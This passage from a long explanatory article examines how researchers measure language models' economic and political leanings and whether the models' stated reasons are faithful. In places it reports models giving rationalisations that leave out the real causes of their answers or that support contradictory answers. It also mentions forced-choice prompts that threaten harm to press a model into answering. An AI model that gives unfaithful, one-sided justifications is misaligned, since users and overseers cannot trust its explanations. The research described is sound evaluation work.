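Unemployment and inequality are near the top in both the July and December versions, and inflation and debt are lower down. Growth moved from the bottom of the list to the top group. Environmental harm and financial stability were among the strongest influences in July but are missing from the results in the December abstract.

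Chupilkin does not explain the reversal in the new abstract, but mentions changes that could have contributed. The revision focuses on leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whereas the main July results came from GPT-4o mini alone. "Most" of these leading models strongly preferred high growth, so at least one may not have. The revision also adds tests that vary the numbers in the forecasts. The models responded in intuitive ways but not always in proportion. For example, they showed loss aversion, tending to react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size.

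Loss aversion makes the choice of levels even more important. A fall in growth from 1% to −0.5% and a rise from 2% to 3.5% are both steps of 1.5 percentage points. If a model penalizes a shrinking economy heavily, the first step will produce a much larger weight than the second. The exchange rate of 3.5 percentage points of growth per Gini point would then apply only near the levels in the July experiment.

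A larger step in growth probably doesn't explain the reversal by itself. At the July rate of 2 points of score per percentage point, growth would have needed a step of 7 percentage points to match the 14 points for inequality, roughly the difference between a severe recession and a boom. Different models, growth levels that included a recession, or a shorter list of outcomes could each have contributed more. For example, if the forecasts no longer listed environmental harm, the model might have treated growth as a sign of good news in general.

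It would be a mistake to cite the paper's July numbers alongside its December conclusion. The +3 for growth is one small model's response to a single step of 1.5 percentage points. It is not evidence that language models in general give growth little weight, and the revision suggests the opposite. The low weights on inflation and debt are more secure because they appear in both versions.

The revision also tested specific scenarios. Even in monetary policy, where controlling inflation is normally a central bank's main task, the models strongly preferred low unemployment and low inequality. They adjusted to the context, but their priorities stayed largely the same, whereas we would expect a person acting as a central banker to give inflation more weight. This result is harder to attribute to the step sizes because it concerns how the models respond to a change in setting.

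### Whether the weights lean left

Both versions have "Left Leaning Models" in the title. The signs of the weights do not support this description, because people of nearly any political view would prefer less unemployment, inflation, debt and environmental damage, and more growth. Inequality is the most plausible exception, since some people on the right are indifferent to it as long as everyone's income rises. Evidence of a left lean must therefore come from the relative sizes of the weights, which depend on the steps.

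The largest weight in the July results was on unemployment, which is weak evidence of a lean. Di Tella, MacCulloch and Oswald (2000), in *Preferences over Inflation and Unemployment*, used happiness surveys to show that citizens in general care about both unemployment and inflation. Di Tella and MacCulloch (2005), in *Partisan Social Happiness*, compared left-wing and right-wing people in wealthy countries between 1975 and 1992. Higher unemployment and higher inflation went with lower happiness in both groups, but people on the left minded unemployment more, relative to inflation, than people on the right did.

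GPT-4o mini's weight on unemployment was more than twice its weight on inflation (16 against 7), which is the direction one would expect from a left-wing respondent. But a right-wing respondent might also have a ratio above one, and if conservatives' weights were also about 16 and 7, the model's ratio would show no lean. The ratio also depends on the size of the steps, and doubling the step for inflation could bring it close to one. We can't say which group the model resembles without knowing how conservatives and liberals would score the same forecasts. That would be fairly easy to find out, because conjoint experiments were designed for people.

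The large penalties for inequality and environmental harm are better evidence for the label, since the left usually emphasizes both issues. But the penalty for government debt, a traditional worry of fiscal conservatives, was three times the reward for growth, which counts against the label. The strong preference for growth in the December version weakens the case further. Questionnaires often treat growth and equality as competing goals. For example, one statement in Wachter and colleagues' test is that the government should put opportunities for growth ahead of economic equality. A model that gives both a large weight could agree or disagree with that statement.

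The weights also do not show whether a model favors markets or intervention, because those terms describe the means of economic policy and the seven outcomes are mostly ends. A libertarian who believes that deregulation creates jobs can put as much weight on unemployment as a socialist who wants the government to hire people. The same data could give a more direct answer. If a model gave a government program a higher average score than a market reform when both had the same 128 forecasts, the difference would reflect something about the policies themselves and would be closer to a stance than any of the seven weights.

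### What a single number leaves out

Even with ideal steps and a comparison with people, a number given without explanation might be an unstable measure of how much a model prefers one thing to another. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, examined this with investments instead of policies. A typical prompt offered one portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, and another with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. Each of the twelve models tested had to reply with a single letter.

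The single letter makes the mathematics convenient. Before a model produces a word or letter, it computes a number called a logit for each candidate. If the logits for A and B are *u*_A and *u*_B, the odds of A against B are

*P*(A) / *P*(B) = e^((*u*_A − *u*_B) / *τ*)

where *τ* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The gap between the logits therefore measures how strongly the model favors one option. Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly where a model's internals were open to inspection, and estimated the gap from repeated answers where they were not.

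The models passed several tests of consistency. They almost always preferred a portfolio that was better on both counts, and they hardly ever preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. All twelve were averse to risk, though to different degrees. The order of a model's preferences was fairly stable, but their strength was not. Moving an option to another place in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and so could adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the others and should have made no difference.

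This instability is easy to miss when the model strongly favors one option, as an invented example shows. At a temperature of 1, a model with a gap of 3 picks A 95% of the time. If a change in the layout cuts the gap by 0.5, the model still picks A 92% of the time. With an initial gap of 0.2, the same change lowers A's share from 55% to 43%, so the model's favorite switches.

A conjoint experiment with scores measures the strength of a preference, which is the less stable part. If policy scores behave like portfolio choices, a change of layout probably wouldn't reverse the order of unemployment (−16) and growth (+3), because the gap is so large. The order of unemployment and inequality (−14) is much less certain, however many times the model answers. An experiment on a language model needs to randomize the order of the features, as Hainmueller and colleagues did for each respondent, so that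 no feature benefits from its place in the list.

Buchanan and Foster compare such one-step answers to System 1, psychologists' term for fast, associative human thinking. Unlike many newer models, GPT-4o mini does not work through a problem privately before it replies, so telling it to give only an integer also removes its chance to compare the outcomes step by step. The score therefore measures the model's default reaction, which is useful to know if a company plans to have the model rate thousands of proposals automatically. The score is less informative about what the model would tell someone who asked whether a stimulus was a good idea and expected an argument.

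We also cannot tell from the number why a model prefers one policy to another. A penalty of 14 points for inequality could reflect either a judgment that unequal incomes are unfair or a prediction that inequality will slow growth or cause unrest after the forecast period.

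## What changes when the model must give reasons

To find out why a model penalizes inequality by 14 points, researchers can add a justification requirement, which is an instruction to give reasons for each answer. This instruction is part of the prompt, so it can change the score it is meant to explain. The effect depends on whether the model gives its reasons before or after the answer.

### Reasons first or answer first

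A researcher who wants the reasons first could write:

> The government should raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. Explain your reasoning in two sentences. Then choose one answer: strongly disagree, disagree, neither agree nor disagree, agree or strongly agree.

To get the answer first, the researcher only has to swap the two instructions:

> The government should raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. Choose one answer: strongly disagree, disagree, neither agree nor disagree, agree or strongly agree. Then explain your reasoning in two sentences.

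Since a model's own words become part of the text it continues, its reasons under the first prompt, *r*, depend on the prompt, *q*, and its answer, *a*, depends on both. The probability of an answer is therefore an average over all the reasons the model might have written, weighted by how likely it was to write them:

*P*(*a* | *q*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *q*) × *P*(*a* | *q*, *r*)

Suppose a model opens with low pay 60% of the time and agrees in 90% of those cases. The other 40% of the time, it opens with job losses and agrees in 30% of those cases. Overall, it agrees 66% of the time. If a small change to the prompt made it open with job losses 70% of the time, it would agree only 48% of the time, even though its rate of agreement after each opening argument had not changed.

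Under the second prompt, the model chooses an answer based only on the prompt, then writes reasons that fit both the prompt and the answer. Because the reasons come after the answer, they cannot have influenced it. If sampling produces "agree" in one conversation and "disagree" in the next, the user will probably read a fluent defense each time.

Both prompts are more informative alongside a third that asks for the answer alone. If the reasons-first answers differ from the unexplained ones, the model's quick stance changes once it has written out some arguments. The answer-first prompt shows which arguments the model gives for its quick stance. It also serves as a control. The model answers before it writes any reasons, so any difference from the unexplained answers must come from the instruction itself or from chance.

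This logic applies less clearly to the many newer models that reason privately before they reply. An answer-first prompt controls only the order of the visible text, and the private reasoning may already have shaped the answer.

### When the request alone moves the score

Asking a model for reasons can change its scores a great deal. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models rate two international policies from 0 to 100. The economic policy was a shared digital platform for customs paperwork, and the security policy was a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. The text of each policy varied only in a sentence naming the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter. In one condition the models gave only a score, and in the other they gave a score followed by a justification of up to 100 words. The table shows the average scores for each condition.

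| Model | US support | Chinese support | Russian support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 → 82.2 | 66.6 → 70.2 | 63.2 → 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 → 72.0 | 54.5 → 53.9 | 56.9 → 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 → 85.0 | 49.9 → 69.2 | 36.2 → 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 → 74.8 | 84.8 → 61.5 | 81.0 → 47.8 |

In the number-only condition, DeepSeek was by far the most even of the four models, with a gap of about 4 points between US and Russian support. When it also had to justify its scores, the gap grew to 27 points. Gemini's gap shrank from 49 points to 33. A ranking of the models by neutrality would therefore depend on whether the researcher asked for reasons.

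The prompt listed the score before the justification. If DeepSeek followed that order, it gave the score before writing any reasons, so the request for reasons must have been enough to lower the score. The output format also changed, from a single integer to a structured record, and may have contributed. Each average is based on only 20 answers, but a 33-point drop is too large to attribute to chance.

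Political psychologists have studied a similar effect in people. They sometimes tell participants in advance that they will have to justify their opinions, on the theory that people who expect to defend a view weigh the arguments more carefully. This should counteract motivated reasoning, in which people process information in ways that favor a conclusion they already prefer. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 experiment in which about 1,070 people gave their opinions of a 2007 energy law. Participants who expected to justify their party affiliation moved toward their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion of the law did not change their opinions on average. But in a 2015 experiment, prompts for accuracy raised support for fracking and carbon nanotubes among people who had read politicized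 claims about the science.

Pate and colleagues ran these two experiments and two others on ten language models. In their "reason justification" condition, they told the model that it would have to justify its opinion, as in the 2014 experiment. But in the main runs the models replied only with numbers, so they never gave a justification. Across the 15 conditions of the energy experiment, GPT-4o mini matched the human pattern most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.53 (1 would mean the same order of conditions). Most other models were below 0.3.

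The instruction had a clearer effect on whether models answered. In the energy experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave no opinion when the prompt did not mention justification. Claude 3 Haiku had trouble only when the prompt asked it to justify a party affiliation. Some of the missing answers may not be refusals, because models that reason privately could have used up their length limit before they replied. Either way, the average of the remaining answers can shift simply because the model answered in different cases.

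In a further test, five models without private reasoning had to give their reasons before their numbers. This eliminated most of the missing answers but did not bring the results closer to the human ones. The answers did become more coherent. In two of the experiments, one of them partly about tax cuts, the models also rated how strong the arguments on each side were. Support for a policy should rise when the arguments in its favor seem stronger, and it tracked these ratings more closely in six of the seven comparisons with enough data. For GPT-4o mini in the experiment that included tax cuts, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.90 for people. A plausible explanation is that the model's ratings and opinion both followed from the reasoning it had just written.

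### From forced choices to free text

Much of the early evidence on models' politics came from prompts that didn't let the models give reasons. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, ten of which pressed the model to pick one of the four listed answers. The paper also tested how this pressure affected ten models of the time, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

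In the first test, the prompt listed the possible answers but did not insist that the model pick one. Three of the four GPT versions never gave a usable answer, and even the most compliant model, from Mistral, did so for only 76% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 63% argued for both sides, 22% argued for one side, and only 6% were outright refusals. So a forced choice mostly suppresses balanced answers, which many people would call neutral.

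Next, they tried four ways of forcing a choice. In the mildest, they told the model to reply only with the label. In the harshest, they added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 rarely complied with any of them. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A study's results could therefore depend on the wording of this instruction, which many earlier publications did not include.

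Finally, GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model wrote free text, such as a blog post or an opinion piece, that had to take a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-4 classified the answers and matched human readers at least 99% of the time. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. The Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model changed from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. Each result was a majority over ten wordings in each format, so one odd phrasing cannot explain the changes.

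On the economic axis, about two-thirds of the changes went from left to right. Every majority that flipped went from "agree" to "disagree," which suggests that much of the shift came from a tendency to agree with multiple-choice propositions or to disagree in essays, rather than from models becoming more market-oriented when they write at length. If agreeing with most of the affected propositions counts as left, either tendency would produce an apparent shift to the right.

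Newer results are also evidence against a general shift to the right. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models and found that reasoning in free text before choosing an option systematically changed their positions on the Political Compass Test. Turning on Qwen's thinking mode moved its economic scores to the left.

### Two sentences before the choice

A blog post differs from a multiple-choice answer in length, genre and audience, so it is hard to tell which of these changed the stance. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) ran a narrower check, similar to the reasons-first prompt for the minimum wage but about geopolitics. They gave seven small open models descriptions of conflicts between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. In the main test the models gave only their choice, while in the check they first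 wrote one or two sentences of explanation.

Every model gave a usable choice at least 97% of the time, and six of the seven kept the sign of their forced-choice score, so those that had favored China still did, and those that had disfavored it still did. The exception, Baichuan, scored close to neutral both times. This is good evidence that giving a short explanation does not usually reverse a strong preference.

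The strength of the preferences was much less stable. Qwen favored China by odds of about 18 to 1 without an explanation but only about 2 to 1 with one. Gemma's odds against China rose from nearly 3 to 1 without an explanation to about 100 to 1 with one, and GLM's rose from almost even to about 12 to 1. These odds come from the probabilities each model assigned to the letters just before it answered. Once a model has written two sentences in favor of one country, its choice of letter is nearly settled, so the odds partly measure how definite the explanation was.

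In its letter answers, however, Qwen chose China only about half the time after explaining itself. Bladon and Bent attribute this to position effects that canceled out when the two countries swapped places. Buchanan and Foster found similar effects when models chose between investments. In three of four small models, explaining before choosing greatly strengthened the preference for options based on their place in the list, and in the fourth it reversed the direction of that preference. For Llama 3.1, the estimated position effect rose from 0.17 to 2.63. Asking for reasons therefore doesn't necessarily make an answer less arbitrary.

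The closest economic equivalent is *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which asked about proposals for affordable housing either an eighth of a mile or two miles from a resident's home. Three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about support and voting in three formats: choice only, choice followed by a brief explanation, and explanation followed by choice. The table shows how often each format with an explanation produced a different answer from choice only, out of 360 comparisons per format and model.

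| Model | Answer first: changed (%) | Reasons first: changed (%) | Reasons first: average shift on a 4-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.6 | 20.6 | −0.16 |
| Phi-4 | 20.6 | 29.7 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 35.3 | −0.36 |

Each answer was sampled separately, so some would have differed even with identical prompts. The answer-first column roughly indicates how many. Qwen and Gemma almost always repeated their unexplained answer when the explanation came afterward, so most of their changes in the reasons-first column probably come from the reasoning. Much of Phi's change could be chance. Its changes went in both directions about equally often, so its average hardly moved.

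The explanations differed too. Those written before the choice mentioned distance 14 to 34 percentage points more often than those written after it, and Qwen's mentioned affordability 15 points less often. This resembles the invented model whose answer depended on which argument it gave first. But Cai and colleagues caution that they did not test whether the content of the explanations caused the changes.

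The models in this experiment were also playing assigned roles, such as a Republican homeowner with a mortgage. The results show that a model's answer to an economic question can depend on whether it gives its reasons before or after the answer, but they don't show how much that order would shift a model's own stance on the minimum wage.

The effect of asking for reasons may be smaller in models that already reason privately. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked models to make risky choices with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a full mathematical derivation. For most conversational models, a short explanation brought the choices closer to those of a textbook rational decision-maker. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, chose much the same way in all three formats, as one would expect if they had already worked through the problem before writing anything visible.

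### Whether reasoning gives a better answer

If the two formats disagree, simulations of real surveys offer a partial test of which one to trust, because the researcher can compare the model's answers with what people said. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) gave ten open models descriptions of survey participants and asked the models to predict each person's answers, mostly about how they voted. They compared eight ways of getting an answer and collected 32 million simulated responses.

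Ahnert and colleagues tested one method in which the model could only fill in a field with one of the listed options, and another that added a field for reasoning before the answer. Adding reasoning made predictions of individual vote choices slightly worse in one American and two German surveys, but slightly improved predictions of individuals' answers to questions about social and cultural change. When they compared whole groups instead of individuals, reasoning improved the match between predicted and actual answers in three of the four surveys. They conclude that reasoning did not consistently help.

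How researchers extracted the unexplained answer mattered more than whether they asked for reasons. Some researchers read the answer from the probabilities of the model's first word instead of having the model write it. Among the largest models, answers from this method changed a great deal when Ahnert and colleagues reordered or relabeled the options. Agreement across these versions was 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for the restricted field and 0.69 for the field with reasoning. Researchers who find a difference between "number only" and "with reasons" should therefore check that they extracted both answers in the same way.

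These results don't establish which format reveals a model's real stance on the minimum wage, because there is no participant's answer to compare the model's with. The better format depends on the use. For high-stakes uses, Chupilkin recommends testing both, which seems right given how differently DeepSeek behaved in each.

Written answers can also expose problems with the question. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey designers have long used open-ended questions to learn how people understand the wording, and recommends the same for language models. If a model disagrees with raising the minimum wage because "a national minimum of $25 would hurt poorer states," the researcher learns which amount the answer assumes. Ma and colleagues found that only 11 of 53 studies that used models to simulate people collected any free text.

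### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

These explanations may not describe what produced the answer, which is the main objection to reading them as reasons. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does describe this. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard for faithfulness, under which the stated steps must correctly describe the causes of the answer within the model's computation and leave out no critical cause. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before answering.

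A reasons-first explanation can still fail this test, because the model might have answered "agree" whatever reasons it wrote. An answer-first explanation cannot have caused the answer, but it could still describe the cause correctly, just as a person can give an honest account of a decision afterward.

Researchers can test faithfulness by tampering with the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a mistake in a crucial step, the model was probably not relying on that step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted it better than model size did. In another experiment it cites, corrupting a step beyond about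 70–85% of the way through the reasoning no longer affected the answer, apparently because the answer was already settled.

Editing the written reasoning is an indirect test, since an edit can also confuse the model or prompt it to correct the mistake. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore changes the model's internal activity in a way that should produce a specific different answer, then checks whether the model gives that answer. It also runs a standard text-based test on the same items to measure how much the two tests disagree.

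Other evidence comes from ordinary prompts. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and explained that the show had been a big hit, but this explanation left out a cause of the choice. The paper also describes research by Arcuschin and colleagues in which leading models sometimes answered "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and also when asked whether Y is greater than X, and gave reasoning to support each answer.

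Researchers could easily adapt these methods to economic policy. Suppose a model supports a $15 minimum wage on the grounds that few workers would lose their jobs. A researcher could change "few" to "many" in the model's reasoning and let it continue to an answer. If it still supports the policy just as often, the claim about jobs had little effect on its answer. If the prompt asks for the answer before the reasons, the researcher could instead use the question to tell the model to suppose that one in ten low-wage workers would lose their job. To look for contradictions, the researcher could ask whether a higher minimum wage helps poor families more than a larger tax credit does, and then ask in a new conversation whether the tax credit helps them more.

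Many faithfulness tests use questions with a correct answer, such as which of two numbers is larger. The percentages they report may not apply to policy questions, where several reasons can support the same stance and removing one need not change it. For example, someone who supports a higher minimum wage because they think it is fair and reduces poverty could give up one of those reasons and still support it.

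### What a justification can still reveal

Users read a model's explanation even when it is unfaithful. If a chatbot tells thousands of voters that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate few jobs, that claim can influence them whether or not it influenced the chatbot's answer. Someone can also compare the claim with research on employment, which would be impossible if the chatbot had only answered "agree."

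An explanation also shows which considerations the model left out. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) had models answer yes or no and then briefly explain. On matters of opinion, they tended to select arguments that supported their answer and often disregarded opposing ones. For a user who wants both sides, this is a failure of neutrality regardless of which side the model chose. But the format is partly responsible, because asking for a yes or no and a brief explanation encourages a one-sided defense. The Washington Post's test allowed only 30 words, which leaves room for little else. A consideration missing from the explanation may also still have affected the answer.

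Readers can spot contradictions between a model's explanations whether or not those explanations are faithful to its computation. If a model writes that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate few jobs when it defends the policy, and many jobs when it attacks it, at least one of the claims is wrong. A difference in emphasis is harder to judge. A model might warn that tariffs raise prices but not mention prices when it discusses the minimum wage, and an economist could reasonably think that tariffs affect prices more.

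Explanations are most informative when an experiment has already established what changed the answer. In Chupilkin's study, scores given with justifications were lower when the same policy had Russian instead of European support, so the supporter's identity must have caused the drop. DeepSeek wrote in its justifications that "EU support adds credibility" but that Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives." The randomized comparison alone would have revealed the penalty, but not that the model presented it as a matter of trust. DeepSeek hardly penalized Russian support when it gave only a number, so its stated distrust cannot explain the scores it gave without justifications.

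## Turning written reasons into a measurement

A test with hundreds of questions and a dozen models produces thousands of explanations, so researchers have to turn the text into numbers or categories to compare them. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, had 15 models vote on economic propositions and explain their votes, then converted each explanation into a position on the same five-point scale as the votes. The converted explanations were more extreme than the votes, and apparently closer to a different school of economists. Whether these differences reflect the models' positions depends on how well the conversion works.

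### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

The propositions came from the Kent A. Clark Center, whose panel voted on the $9 minimum wage. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes the panelists as senior faculty at elite research universities in the United States and Europe. They mark how strongly they agree or disagree with a proposition and how confident they are, and can add a comment. Recent topics include non-compete clauses, occupational licensing and a global minimum tax on companies. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, since September 2022 a "substantial" effect in the polls has meant one large enough to matter, and a "measurable" effect has meant one whose direction is clear but which experts might disagree about calling substantial. These definitions partly address David Cutler's worry about the word "noticeably."

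Gürdal and Torul collected 885 propositions from November 2011 to January 2026, along with 45,983 answers from 179 economists. They tested three models each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. A single prompt told the model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to choose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree," then give its reasoning in one or two sentences and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The temperature was zero, so the models always wrote the most probable word. Gürdal and Torul did not switch on private reasoning for any model, although two of the DeepSeek models use it by default.

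The models' votes matched the economists' most common answer 58% of the time on average, ranging from 45% for Grok 4.1 to 65% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Gürdal and Torul call this accuracy, but they acknowledge that the most common answer can be wrong, and that only a minority may support it when the panel is split. The models matched that answer less often on propositions that divided the economists or left many of them unsure. Every model also matched it less often on the 134 propositions about what should happen than on the 751 about what does happen. The gap ranged from 2.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 15.6 for Grok 3.

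Some of the matches could come from memory, because the prompt mentions the poll by its old name and the center publishes the results. Gürdal and Torul tested whether errors jumped on propositions published after a model's training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by about a fifth of a scale point, while Claude 3 Haiku's showed no clear change. Both models are old, so the test gives little evidence of how much the newer ones rely on published results.

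The models were also more confident than the economists, averaging 7.5 out of 10 compared with 5.8. Grok 4.1 had the highest average confidence of the vendors' newest models (8.4), even though it matched the panel least often.

The models agreed with each other much more than the economists did. On average, two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, while two economists did so 39.1% of the time. Models from the same vendor agreed only slightly more often (70.8%) than models from different vendors (69.2%).

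Part of this gap arises because the models used fewer of the available answers. If every respondent answered at random, but in the same overall proportions as the real votes, two models would still agree about 44% of the time and two economists about 28%, which accounts for roughly half of the gap. The other half is harder to explain this way, because on the propositions that most divided the economists, pairs of models still agreed 61% of the time and pairs of economists only 31%. The same answer about a tariff from three vendors' models is therefore weaker confirmation than the same answer from three economists.

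### From a sentence to a position

Gürdal and Torul converted the explanations with a method called semantic similarity rating. It relies on embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a specialized model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Researchers compare two embeddings, *e* and *r*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*e*, *r*) = (*e* · *r*) / (|*e*| |*r*|)

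The result is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common.

For each proposition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five reference justifications, one for each possible answer. For a $15 minimum wage, the "strongly disagree" reference might state that the increase would certainly destroy a great many jobs, and the "agree" reference that it would probably raise incomes at a modest cost. An OpenAI embedding model then measured how similar a tested model's explanation was to each of the five. If *s*ₖ is the similarity to reference *k*, that reference's share of the rating is

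*π*ₖ = e^(*s*ₖ / *T*) / (e^(*s*₁ / *T*) + … + e^(*s*₅ / *T*))

This is the softmax, the same kind of formula that turns a model's logits into probabilities. Gürdal and Torul set *T* to 0.01. The expected vote is the average of the positions 1 to 5, weighted by their shares. Here is an invented example:

| Reference justification | Similarity | Share of the rating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree (1) | 0.60 | 0.2 |
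| Disagree (2) | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| Uncertain (3) | 0.64 | 8.9 |
| Agree (4) | 0.66 | 65.6 |
| Strongly agree (5) | 0.65 | 24.1 |

The expected vote is about 4.1, slightly above "agree."

The five similarities are nearly equal, but the low value of *T* turns them into a clear result. At *T* = 0.01, each additional 0.01 of similarity multiplies a reference's weight by about 2.7. If the similarity to "strongly agree" were 0.67 instead of 0.65, its share of the total weight would rise from 24% to 70%, and the expected vote would rise to 4.7. With the original similarities and *T* = 0.1, the expected vote would be 3.3, close to "uncertain." Gürdal and Torul report that moderate changes in *T* did not alter their main findings.

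The method comes from market research. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had language models play shoppers and comment on personal care products. A remark such as "I'd probably buy it" could mean 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so they wanted a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. Their formula also spreads the probabilities more evenly. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from each of them, then divides each result by the sum of the results. In the example above, this gives "strongly agree" 29%, "agree" 35% and an expected vote of about 3.8.

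Maier and colleagues could check their results against 9,300 answers from real shoppers in 57 surveys. When GPT-4o gave its ratings directly as numbers, it mostly answered 3, and the similarity between the simulated and real distributions was only 0.26, where 1 means identical. Converting its written comments into ratings raised the similarity to 0.88. But they averaged over six sets of reference statements, which they had tuned by hand for these surveys, and they warn that the choice of statements affects the ratings. Enthusiasm is also easier to detect in a comment about body wash than in a sentence about labor demand.

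### Mild votes and strong reasons

The table compares the economists' votes with the models' votes and the average shares from the models' explanations. It leaves out economists who gave no opinion.

| Answer | Economists' votes (%) | Models' votes (%) | Models' reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16.0 | 0.1 | 22.3 |
| Agree | 40.6 | 59.9 | 24.2 |
| Uncertain | 25.6 | 12.5 | 18.7 |
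| Disagree | 14.1 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8 | 2.7 | 13.9 |

The models almost never chose "strongly agree" as their answer, but it made up 22.3% of the rating of their written reasons. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' reasoning contains strong convictions, and that post-training probably suppresses them when a model has to choose a label.

However, the 22.3% is an average share of the rating, not a count of strongly worded explanations. The explanation in the worked example was closest to "agree," but 24% of its rating still went to "strongly agree." If every explanation were rated like that one, the average for "strongly agree" would be 24%, even though no explanation was closest to "strongly agree." Maier and colleagues used the spread to represent how ambiguous a text is, not how forceful it is.

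The shares in the reasons column are also fairly even, ranging from 14% to 24%. A conversion that could not distinguish the five positions at all would give each of them 20%. The two extremes add up to 36%, less than the 40% they would have with equal shares, although Gürdal and Torul describe the distribution as polarized. The overall direction also changed little. On the scale from 1 to 5, the average is 3.3 for the models' votes and 3.2 for their reasons.

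The models almost never voted "strongly agree," and this result is firmer because it does not depend on embeddings. However, the temperature of zero may exaggerate it. Suppose a model gave "agree" a probability of 55% and "strongly agree" 40% on every proposition. It would never vote "strongly agree" at a temperature of zero, but would do so 40% of the time at an ordinary setting. Repeating the votes at an ordinary temperature would show how much of the scarcity of "strongly agree" votes comes from the setting.

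### How much the conversion adds

When Gürdal and Torul rounded the expected votes to whole numbers and compared them with the economists' most common answers, the average match rate fell from 58% to 34%, and the average correlation with the economists' mean answer fell from 0.68 to 0.44. Gürdal and Torul take this as evidence that models often pick the economists' answer but reason differently.

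Random error in the conversion would have the same effect. Maier and colleagues judged their method by how closely it reproduced people's answers, and by that standard the converted reasons did worse here than the models' votes. The conversion did not bring the overall distribution closer to the economists' either. When the answers are added up from the bottom of the scale, the largest gap from the economists' distribution is about 16 percentage points for the models' votes and 17 for their reasons. This does not prove that the conversion failed, because models need not reason like economists, but we would want to see it work on texts whose positions are known.

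Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested semantic similarity rating on 69 short survey answers that already had human ratings. It matched the human rating exactly for 65–67% of them with one embedding model and 77% with the one that Gürdal and Torul used. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, which read the answers and rated them directly, were right 87% and 83% of the time. Arguments about economic policy are probably harder to rate than these answers, which were mostly about topics such as satisfaction, trust and ease of use, in plain language ("It was okay. Nothing terrible but nothing great").

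The wording of the references made a large difference. In a pilot with 17 texts, replacing formal survey phrases with everyday language raised the share of exact ratings by 29 percentage points. Adding the survey question to each reference lowered that share by 17 points in the pilot and 7 points in the larger test, because the shared words made the references more alike. Gürdal and Torul's five references all discuss the same proposition, so they probably share much of their vocabulary too.

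Embeddings can also miss a reversal of meaning. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) reports that a standard embedding model gave "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real" a similarity of 0.9. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences about the availability of research grants had nearly the same meaning and a similarity of 0.96, but negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. *Silicon Experts* used a different embedding model, but the weakness matters for economic arguments because "would eliminate few jobs" and "would eliminate many jobs" differ by one word. At *T* = 0.01, an error of 0.02 in one similarity can change which answer gets most of the weight.

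A researcher could check the conversion on real economists fairly easily, because panelists can comment on their votes. The researcher would convert those comments to scores in the same way and compare the scores with the votes. If comments from economists who voted "strongly agree" averaged 3.5, the conversion would be greatly understating how strongly they agree. The check would be imperfect, since an economist may use the comment to add a caveat, but it would give a baseline for the models.

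Another problem is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the references and was also one of the tested models. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that this could favor Claude models. Sonnet's votes and reasons matched each other more closely than any other model's, with an average gap of 0.63 scale points compared with about 0.75 across all 15 models. Sonnet may be more consistent, or its explanations may resemble the references because both are in its own style.

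### Which economists the models resemble

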